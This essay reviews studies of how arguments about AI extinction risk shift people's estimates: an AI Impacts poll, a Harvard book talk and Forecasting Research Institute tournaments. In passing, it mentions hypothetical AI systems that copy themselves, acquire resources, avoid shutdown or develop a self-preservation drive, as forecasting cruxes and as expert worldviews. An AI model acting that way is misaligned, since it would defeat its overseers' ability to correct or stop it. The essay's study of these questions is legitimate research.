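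In Field's survey, people who were less familiar with AI safety ideas also tended to be less worried. If that is true of the public, and warnings mainly raise concern among newcomers, hearing the case for extinction risk would narrow the gap in concern between worried and unworried people. But the link between familiarity and worry was weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23.

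## What happens when people hear both sides of the AI extinction argument?

Only two studies seem to have measured people's risk estimates before and after giving them arguments on both sides. In a 2024 online poll, most of the people who changed their estimates after reading both sides lowered them, but at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, most of those who changed their estimates raised them. Neither study was designed to test whether believers' and sceptics' estimates move further apart, but both offer some evidence about it.

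### Objections with no reply

The poll came from AI Impacts, a research organisation best known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, and Nathan Young had compiled a list of arguments that AI is an existential risk. They wondered whether the public would be unimpressed by the same arguments they were. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the result "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody analysed it carefully or checked it for errors.

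About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humans to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one short argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the risk again.

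AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a good idea of what they read. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because humans think and coordinate better, so AI, which will in effect be a species with superior abilities, will dominate humans. The first of three objections is that human dominance may come from culture and stored knowledge rather than individual brainpower. The second is that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. The third is that powerful countries may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out. The list doesn't reply to any of these objections, so readers had to decide for themselves whether elephants and beetles were a fair comparison.

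In the first round, the objections appeared underneath each argument, and people mostly became less worried. Among the 40 people for whom AI Impacts gives figures, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. This confused Grace and Young because people often lowered their estimates while calling the argument fairly compelling. When they cut the objections in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall. In the 500-person round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent kept them the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

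The fall among the 40 is hard to attribute to chance. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about 1 in 80 polls. The evidence for the rise in the large round is weaker, even though that round had far more people. Twenty and 15 percent of 500 are about 100 and 75 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 times in 100.

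Almost the same share of people became more worried with the objections (17.5 percent) as without them (20 percent), but many more became less worried (52.5 percent, compared with 15 percent without). The objections seem to have mainly affected people who would otherwise not have changed their minds, while a small group became more worried regardless. Any polarization would show up in that small group, but it was only seven of 40 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 percent.

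Grace and Young also didn't randomly assign people to see the objections. They compared different rounds, so the groups may have differed in who signed up or how they gave their answers. The objections are still the most likely explanation, because the direction of the result changed when the objections were removed, and a difference this large would need a substantial cause.

The pollster's own views are less of a concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought a large AI Impacts survey of experts leaned toward alarm. It adds that the organisation's funders have included Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. But a pollster trying to alarm people probably wouldn't have wanted to find that a few bullet points of objections outweighed the case for extinction risk.

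### Music, sliders and buttons

One of the eleven texts in the poll was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the control at raising people's estimates. People also rated the control the third most compelling of the eleven, although no text averaged above 3 out of 5.

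AI Impacts considers this evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. The ratings may be weaker evidence, since someone could reasonably ignore the introduction and find it compelling that AI will change music. The changes in risk estimates are harder to explain this way. People who read about music had learned nothing about extinction, yet overall their answers were much like everyone else's, so much of the change in the other groups was probably noise too.

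The 15 percent who lowered their estimates after reading a warning are not evidence of a backfire effect. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26 percent to 0, and explained that most people expect AI to turn out well. That person may have had a good reason, or may have given both answers without much thought.

The way people entered their answers also made a large difference. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who used buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which surprised Grace, since a small change of mind usually wouldn't move someone into another range.

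Buttons also produced much lower initial estimates. Young suggested that seeing buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers feel more acceptable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers says that the researchers' answers have also depended on how the questions were framed.

The coding of the answers also affects the results. Across all formats, the average estimate was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent. AI Impacts converted each button's range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, which for 5 to 25 percent is √(5 × 25), or about 11 percent. The median may therefore partly reflect the value assigned to that one button. A person who moved up to it from the 1-to-5 button would count as having risen by nine points, even if their real estimate had risen only from 4 percent to 6, while the average rise in the whole poll was 1.3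 points.

### Moving toward the experts' number

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than the one about music. This is awkward for campaigners, who often cite worried experts, but the figure in the argument may explain the result. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* states that the people best placed to judge often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. Five percent may be substantial for an outcome that severe, but it is far below 24%.

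A commenter under the poll guessed that people first give a higher probability than they believe, then shift toward the experts' figure. This would be anchoring, in which people move their estimates toward a number they have seen, whether or not it is informative. The shift could also be reasonable, since someone with no expertise who says 24 percent and then learns that experts say 5 percent has good reason to lower their estimate. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could tell some people that the 5 percent came from a random number generator.

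If people move toward the 5 percent figure quoted in the argument about experts, those who started higher should come down and those who started lower should go up, which would bring believers and sceptics closer together. AI Impacts doesn't report whether this happened. The quoted figure can't explain why 21 of the 40 people who saw objections became less worried. If Grace and Young divided the texts evenly, only about four of the 40 read the argument about experts, and the other arguments contain no probabilities.

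The ranking may be partly luck. An even split of the 500 people would give about 45 readers per text, and the gap between the share going up and the share going down would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Appeals to experts have had disappointing results in at least one other test, though. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of research that tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Distrust of the messengers is a more likely explanation for that result than anchoring on a low number.

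### How to test the poll for polarization

AI Impacts made its data public and invited others to analyse it, but the post doesn't report how people's reactions depended on their prior positions. The audience polarized if the 7 people who went up started out worried and most of the 21 who went down started out sceptical, and it converged if the reverse was true.

To test for polarization, a researcher could compare the people who saw objections with readers of the music text, who would serve as a makeshift control group. If seeing both sides polarized people, believers would end up higher than music readers who had started in the same place, and sceptics would end up lower. The comparison should be between people who used the same answer format, since the extra noise from sliders can make an audience look as if it is converging.

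A second comparison, with people who read the same arguments without the objections, would show whether the objections affected believers and sceptics differently. Whether reading both sides polarizes people is a separate question. The objections might lower sceptics' estimates of extinction risk more than believers', even if reading both sides left both groups less worried than before.

Forty people are too few for a convincing answer to either question. Suppose 20 of them count as believers and 20 as sceptics, and about half of each group lowered their estimates. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so it would have to exceed 30 points before the test could detect it. Uncertainty about the control group would make a difference even harder to detect, as would people who started near zero and had little room to go lower. A new poll that randomly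 assigned several hundred people to see objections would be much more useful than a clever analysis of this one.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares came to Harvard to talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has long warned about AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and took audience questions for about another 13.

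Kestin had collected counterarguments and questions from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether large language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from data that humans produced. Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, and the audience did hear arguments for and against Soares's position. But Soares was the only person who advocated a position, and Kestin's role was to bring out Soares's case as well as to challenge it.

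About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in might give a high probability under this assumption and a much lower one without it.

The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, with 29 people going up and 6 going down. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the shift because the ranges are wide, and the median doesn't change until enough people cross a boundary, when it moves by a whole range. The share of people who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose only from 57 to 65 percent.

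Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward shift. The ratio compares the hypothesis that someone who changed their answer had a 29-in-35 chance of raising it with the hypothesis that the chance was even. This overstates the evidence a little, because they took the 29 in 35 from the same data. Treating every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible beforehand gives a ratio of about 590 to 1, which is still overwhelming evidence that the answers rose. The remaining uncertainty is about why they rose and whether the same would happen elsewhere.

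The size of the rise depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
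| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar risk estimates. Afterwards, people who knew more tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. This new division isn't attitude polarization, because the two groups hadn't started on opposite sides.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. They rightly call this tentative, since the experts' fall consists of two people. The trend across the other groups is better supported, and the simple explanation is that people who had already read a lot about AI risk probably heard little that was new.

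The link between familiarity and change could also come from faulty memory. Participants reported how much they used to know only after the event, from memory. Those shaken by what they had just heard might have decided that they had known very little before, while those who were unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all already. This would produce the link even if real knowledge made no difference. Asking the question beforehand would have ruled this out.

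### Surer of the same answer

People also left the Harvard event more confident in the risk estimate. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale; 31 people became more confident and 7 became less confident. The share who felt "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17 to 28 percent. Confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.80 points.

Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. The correlation was fairly weak (0.29), and being more confident doesn't make an estimate better. An hour of fluent discussion might make people more confident about almost any subject.

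Confidence, which is one part of attitude strength, seems to have risen even among people who didn't change their estimates. If people who started at 10 percent and people who started at 90 percent both became more confident, that would be hardening on both sides. The study doesn't break down confidence by prior estimate, so we can't tell whether that happened.

### Did believers and sceptics move apart at Harvard?

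Kestin and Soares found that people's estimates before the event didn't significantly predict who changed their minds. This is the closest thing in either study to a test for polarization, and it appears to favour parallel updating. Few sceptics could have lowered their estimates. About 38 of the 89 people started below 40 percent, and even if all six people who lowered their estimates came from that group, the other 32 stayed in the same range or went up.

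The study could have missed some hardening of views, though. A sceptic who went from 15 percent to 6 would have ticked the same box both times, and one who started in the lowest range had no lower box to tick. With 89 people, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study could also have missed a modest tendency for believers' estimates to rise more than sceptics'.

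The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. In the equation

Y = a + bT + cP + dTP,

T is 1 for people who heard the arguments. Everyone in the Harvard surveys heard them, so the data show only the sums a + b and c + d, not c by itself. The number c links people's later estimates (Y) to their earlier ones (P) when they have heard nothing in between, and it is less than 1 if people answer with some noise.

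Suppose the average rise of 6.4 points was the same whatever people believed at the start, and a control group's average would have stayed at 50.5 percent. The event's effect on believers and sceptics then depends only on c, which is unknown.

| Value of c | Effect on someone who began at 12.5% | Effect on someone who began at 87.5% | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +6.4 points | +6.4 points | Parallel updating |
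| 0.9 | +2.6 points | +10.1 points | Both rise, but the gap widens |
| 0.8 | −1.2 points | +13.8 points | Attitude polarization |

In the last row, sceptics' estimates in the control group would have risen by 7.6 points through regression to the mean. The Harvard sceptics' estimates rose by only 6.4 points, so the event would have lowered them by 1.2 points compared with hearing nothing. The same survey answers could therefore come from an audience that moved in parallel or from one that polarized.

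The first two rows seem more likely. People answered both surveys on the same evening, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, which suggests the answers weren't very noisy. Even in the last row, the sceptics barely become more sceptical. But nobody can rule that row out without knowing how a similar group would have answered after, say, an hour's talk on astronomy.

### Opposite directions

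Here are the two audiences side by side, together with the people in the poll who read warnings without objections.

| Audience | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, no objections | 500 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| AI Impacts, with objections | 40 | 17.5% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Harvard event | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |

In each audience that heard both sides, most people who changed their views moved in the same direction. This looks more like a shared shift than polarization, but the evidence is only suggestive without a breakdown of the AI Impacts poll by prior position. The net change at the Munk Debate in Toronto was a few points toward the sceptics, but that doesn't establish which direction is typical.

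The directions might differ for several reasons. Soares had an hour to make his case in person, while the poll's participants read a few sentences on a screen. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are also presumably more open to the extinction argument than people who take online surveys for money. Before the event, 93 percent of the Harvard sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

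AI also improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, so the same argument might have seemed more believable in 2026. The Harvard survey offered only one answer below 5 percent, while the AI Impacts poll offered two, which may have encouraged lower estimates in the AI Impacts poll.

Social pressure could have pushed the Harvard answers up, because people answered the same questions again just after listening to an author explain why everyone might die. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymity reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. The matched results also leave out 40 people who filled in the first survey. If people who found the talk silly were less likely to fill in the second one, the measured rise is larger than the real one.

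Soares co-wrote the study with the evening's moderator, and he also gave the talk and had a book to promote. The basic counts are simple, so their involvement is no reason to doubt them, and the paper openly describes its weaknesses. Because of that involvement, though, someone else should repeat the study, preferably with a committed sceptic on stage. Until then, it is best read as evidence about what happens when a skilled advocate answers questions in front of a sympathetic crowd.

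### Does it help to answer the objection?

At Harvard, Soares could respond to each counterargument that Kestin raised, but in the AI Impacts poll the objections came last and nobody answered them. Decades of research on persuasion are relevant to this difference between the two studies.

Psychologists call a message two-sided if it mentions the opposing case, and they distinguish two-sided messages that refute that case from those that don't. According to the popular summary *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies with 20,111 participants in a 1999 review. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found that two-sided messages that refuted the opposing case were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, while those that didn't refute it were less persuasive. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) found the same order in an experiment with 17 different messages,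 reported in *Testing a model of message sidedness*.

Both AI studies fit this pattern. The unanswered objections reversed the effect of the arguments instead of just weakening it. The arguments alone raised estimates by only about a point, so even a mildly persuasive objection could have turned that rise into a fall.

The fit is easy to overstate. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to mention the other side. They found real but small average effects, and warn that persuaders can't count on them even under the conditions where they should work best. The difference between 15 percent and 52.5 percent of people lowering their estimates is not small, so if it holds up, the content of the objections probably mattered more than the absence of a reply.

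The research also differs from the poll because a typical two-sided message comes from one persuader, who raises the other side's points to win people over. The poll didn't include objections to make the argument look fair and then support it. For some of the arguments, the objections were about as long as the case itself, so participants read something closer to a short debate in which the sceptics spoke last. In a real debate, each side can refute the other, and the research can't be used to predict which side will win.

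A commenter on the AI Impacts poll proposed following every objection with a reply, hoping this would cancel out the effect of merely seeing an objection rather than reverse the result again. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI extinction arguments.

Such an experiment should also record how much people know beforehand, because some readers can answer an objection even when the text doesn't. A believer who has followed the subject for years may already have an answer to the point about elephants and beetles, while a newcomer may find it decisive. Unanswered objections would then lower newcomers' estimates the most, leaving them less worried than the experts. The Harvard audience also divided by familiarity, but there the newcomers were more worried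 than the experts.

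## Do experts and forecasters converge after long argument about AI risk?

At Harvard, the people who already knew most about AI risk were the least likely to change their estimates, but they heard only about an hour of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, has twice had well-informed people argue about AI risk for much longer. Most of their disagreement remained both times.

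### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote forecasts, explained their reasons and commented on each other's work online. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament gave bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted others' forecasts.

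*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the median expert's estimate of AI causing human extinction by 2100 as 3 percent, against 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group's views materially changed the other's over four months of discussion.

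Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread. Another said that replies often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject.

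Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. It would be less puzzling, they say, if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when a wrong forecast was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

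The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Careful Bayesians also don't have to converge if they trust different sources or have already heard each other's arguments.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

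In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and closer contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

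For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
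|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group's median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap | 24.9 points | 19.9 points |
| Concerned median as a multiple of the sceptical one | 250 | 167 |

The medians moved toward each other, so this was not attitude polarization. Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, although each group's median changed by a fifth of its starting value. The median concerned participant still thought a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the median sceptic did.

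The arguments may not have caused even this much convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They would presumably have noticed that without eight weeks of debate. The project had no control group to show how far opinions would have moved anyway. FRI had also chosen people who strongly disagreed, so regression to the mean could have brought the groups slightly closer.

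The sceptics' rise of 0.02 points is too small to mean much. With eleven people, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and people find it hard to put numbers on very small risks. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that the public's estimates were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds rather than percentages. An FRI employee replied that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

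Academics who disagree about other subjects often don't change their minds much either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars whether adversarial collaborations had led them or their opponents to shift their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. These figures come from the scholars' own accounts, not from measured changes in belief. Most of the scholars probably also had experiments to argue over, whereas nobody can run an experiment on human extinction.

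### Looking for a question that would settle it

FRI's participants therefore looked instead for cruxes. A crux is a question, usually with an answer due by 2030, whose answer would change a person's estimate of the long-term risk. If the two groups had disagreed mainly about the next few years, good cruxes would have accounted for much of the gap between their risk estimates.

The questions accounted for very little of the disagreement. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents whose estimates were 22.7 points apart, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5 percent on average, to 21.5 points.

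An invented example shows how a crux can narrow a gap. A believer who puts the risk at 25 percent thinks there is an even chance that testers will find these abilities. She would raise her estimate to 30 percent if they did and lower it to 20 percent if they didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that testers will find them. He would raise his estimate to 5.5 percent if they did and lower it to 0.5 percent if they didn't.

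The gap between them is now 24 points. It would be 24.5 points if the testers found the abilities and 19.5 if they didn't. Using their own probabilities for these two outcomes, the believer expects an average gap of 22 points and the sceptic expects 20.

Both the sceptic and the believer expect their estimates to end up closer together, but only because they disagree about what the testers will find. If they agreed on the chances of each finding, the expected gap in percentage points would equal the present gap, provided the sceptic's estimate never rose above the believer's. This is because a Bayesian's possible future estimates average out to the present estimate. So a crux that would greatly change both people's minds may do nothing to reduce the expected gap. The example also shows that frightening news might not narrow the gap in percentage points, even though the believer's estimate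 would go from 25 times the sceptic's to less than 6 times.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

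### What the early results could settle

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On questions about the International Mathematical Olympiad and three language-model tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

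These results are only weak evidence that the superforecasters should have moved toward the experts, because all four questions depended on how fast AI would improve, which makes them closer to one test than to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term risk estimates, so neither believers nor sceptics can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

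Agreeing that AI will progress faster wouldn't close the whole gap between superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk more than quadrupled, from 0.38 percent to somewhat above 1.5 percent, when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That may still be only about half of the experts' estimate without that assumption, and the experts would presumably have raised theirs if they had assumed the same.

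### Disagreement about dates and mechanisms

FRI's concerned participants and sceptics agreed that AI would become very powerful. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100 were 88 percent and 90 percent, respectively. They differed greatly over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

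When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent. Besides extinction, these outcomes included AI halving the human population or leaving people with very low well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret the closer estimates as evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. That is plausible, but the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so part of the agreement may come from sceptics who expect AI to make people miserable but not to kill them all.

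The groups also started with different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps can predict much. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These worldviews would affect how someone judged almost any new argument about AI, and eight weeks is a short time to abandon one.

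*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public arguments, without bringing opponents together. The researchers used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which guests often discuss AI. The models broke each opinion into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. The researchers sorted these premises into five kinds, then paired optimistic and pessimistic chains and looked for the premises on which the speakers contradicted each other.

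The table gives the results for existential risk. A "root" disagreement is one that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another one first.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

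One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues, much as he did in Toronto, that progress will be gradual and that good AI systems can contain a dangerous one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that people get no second chance after an existential mistake. More facts about present AI systems would probably not resolve their disagreement.

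Koçak and colleagues summarise the podcast's overall dispute about existential risk as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to treat AI as something its makers design and can control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and failures that nobody foresaw.

The results depend on language models sorting premises correctly, and forecasts are often hard to distinguish from claims about causes. Two people checked 200 reasoning chains and neither had reservations about 196, but this tested how well the arguments were extracted, not how well the disagreements were classified. Podcast guests may also not say what really convinced them. The broad conclusion is more believable because FRI's participants, who had weeks to question each other, also disagreed mainly about what AI would do and how the world would respond. Still, values made up 11 percent of the root disagreements on the podcast.

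Evidence should eventually resolve disputes about causes and forecasts, but the most decisive evidence about AI extinction would be a catastrophe, or a century without one. Until then, people can see the same progress in AI and still disagree about whether it will lead to extinction.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Another possibility is that sceptics haven't understood the case for worrying. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this in their project, because both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. But in Field's survey of 111 machine-learning experts, those more familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15 percent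 of those more familiar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about AI safety, and Field recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject. FRI's sceptics show that well-informed people can remain unconvinced, but Field's experts might still change their minds, since a machine-learning engineer who has never heard of scalable oversight is probably less familiar with the arguments than a superforecaster who has spent 80 hours on them.

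Field sees two worldviews among the experts. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. This split resembles the one between design and emergence on the podcast.

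But the data don't establish that experts fall into two camps. Field identified the worldviews from correlations between pairs of answers, some as low as 0.25, and a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to worried would also produce these. Many people held a mixture of views. Before the readings, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If both figures cover the same people, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements.

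These views didn't change significantly after the experts read one of Field's three warnings or the *WIRED* article. Field interprets the similar reactions to such different texts as resistance to changing perspective, which would support the idea that the experts' worldviews are robust.

The sample was too small to support that reading. If a warning had moved the experts as far as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public, the chance of detecting the effect by comparison with the *WIRED* readers would have been only about a quarter, even if answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8. Combining all three warnings would have raised the chance to about a third. Field would have needed roughly 100 people per text for an 80% chance.

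Even if a larger sample had also found no effect, that wouldn't prove that the experts were defensive. One participant objected that the reading extrapolated from a graph, and that the same method would predict transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. This participant had a reason to reject the argument, whether or not it was a good one. None of the texts argued against the risk, so the survey can't show how experts respond to hearing both sides.

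### Persistence or slow convergence?

In FRI's two projects, disagreement persisted, with no sign of attitude polarization. It is harder to tell whether the groups were slowly converging. The collaboration's gap shrank by a fifth in eight weeks. At that rate, the tournament's gap should have shrunk by more than a third over four months of discussion, but neither side materially moved the other. The comparison is rough because the tournament relied on comment threads and had many more questions to cover. Still, steady convergence seems unlikely given this result and the participants who changed their minds because of the news.

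This doesn't conflict with the large changes among newcomers at Harvard, since people who joined an eight-week project on AI risk, especially the experts, had probably already taken many of the arguments into account. More discussion could still help them understand where they disagree, as the search for cruxes did, without giving them much reason to change their forecasts.

If they do change their estimates later, other people's opinions may matter as much as new arguments. For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that something surprising had come to light. Social pressure could also lead people to follow their peers. In either case, a person might hold the same estimate for years, then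 change it quickly once a few peers change theirs.

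## Do people reason about AI risk toward the conclusion they want?

People who have argued about AI risk for months and still disagree may suspect their opponents don't want to be convinced. A worried researcher may think an engineer at an AI company has too much to lose by believing in the danger. The engineer may think the researcher has built a career and a circle of friends around it. If both are right, a debate could polarize its audience, because each listener would use it to defend the answer they wanted.

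Motivated reasoning about AI risk is hard to demonstrate, because people also favour evidence that fits what they already believe, whether or not they want those beliefs to be true. A study would have to show that wanting a conclusion changes how people handle evidence, beyond the effect of their prior beliefs. The clearest example would be two people with the same risk estimate and the same knowledge who hear the same debate and leave with different estimates because one had more to lose if the danger was real.

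### Wanting and expecting

Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that an AI system is dangerous, and then reads a study in which researchers concluded that it is safe. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they did the study well. A good study is right 90 percent of the time, and a bad one is right half the time.

She would expect a good study to call the system safe only 26 percent of the time (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), and a bad one to do so 50 percent of the time. When a study does call it safe, Bayes' rule therefore lowers her probability that the study is a good one from 50 percent to 34 percent. If the same researchers had used the same methods and called the system dangerous, that probability would have risen to 60 percent. A reader who was 80 percent sure that the system was safe would rate the two versions the other way round. This is biased assimilation, and it can occur without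 any desire for a particular conclusion, since the first reader might even hope that the system is safe.

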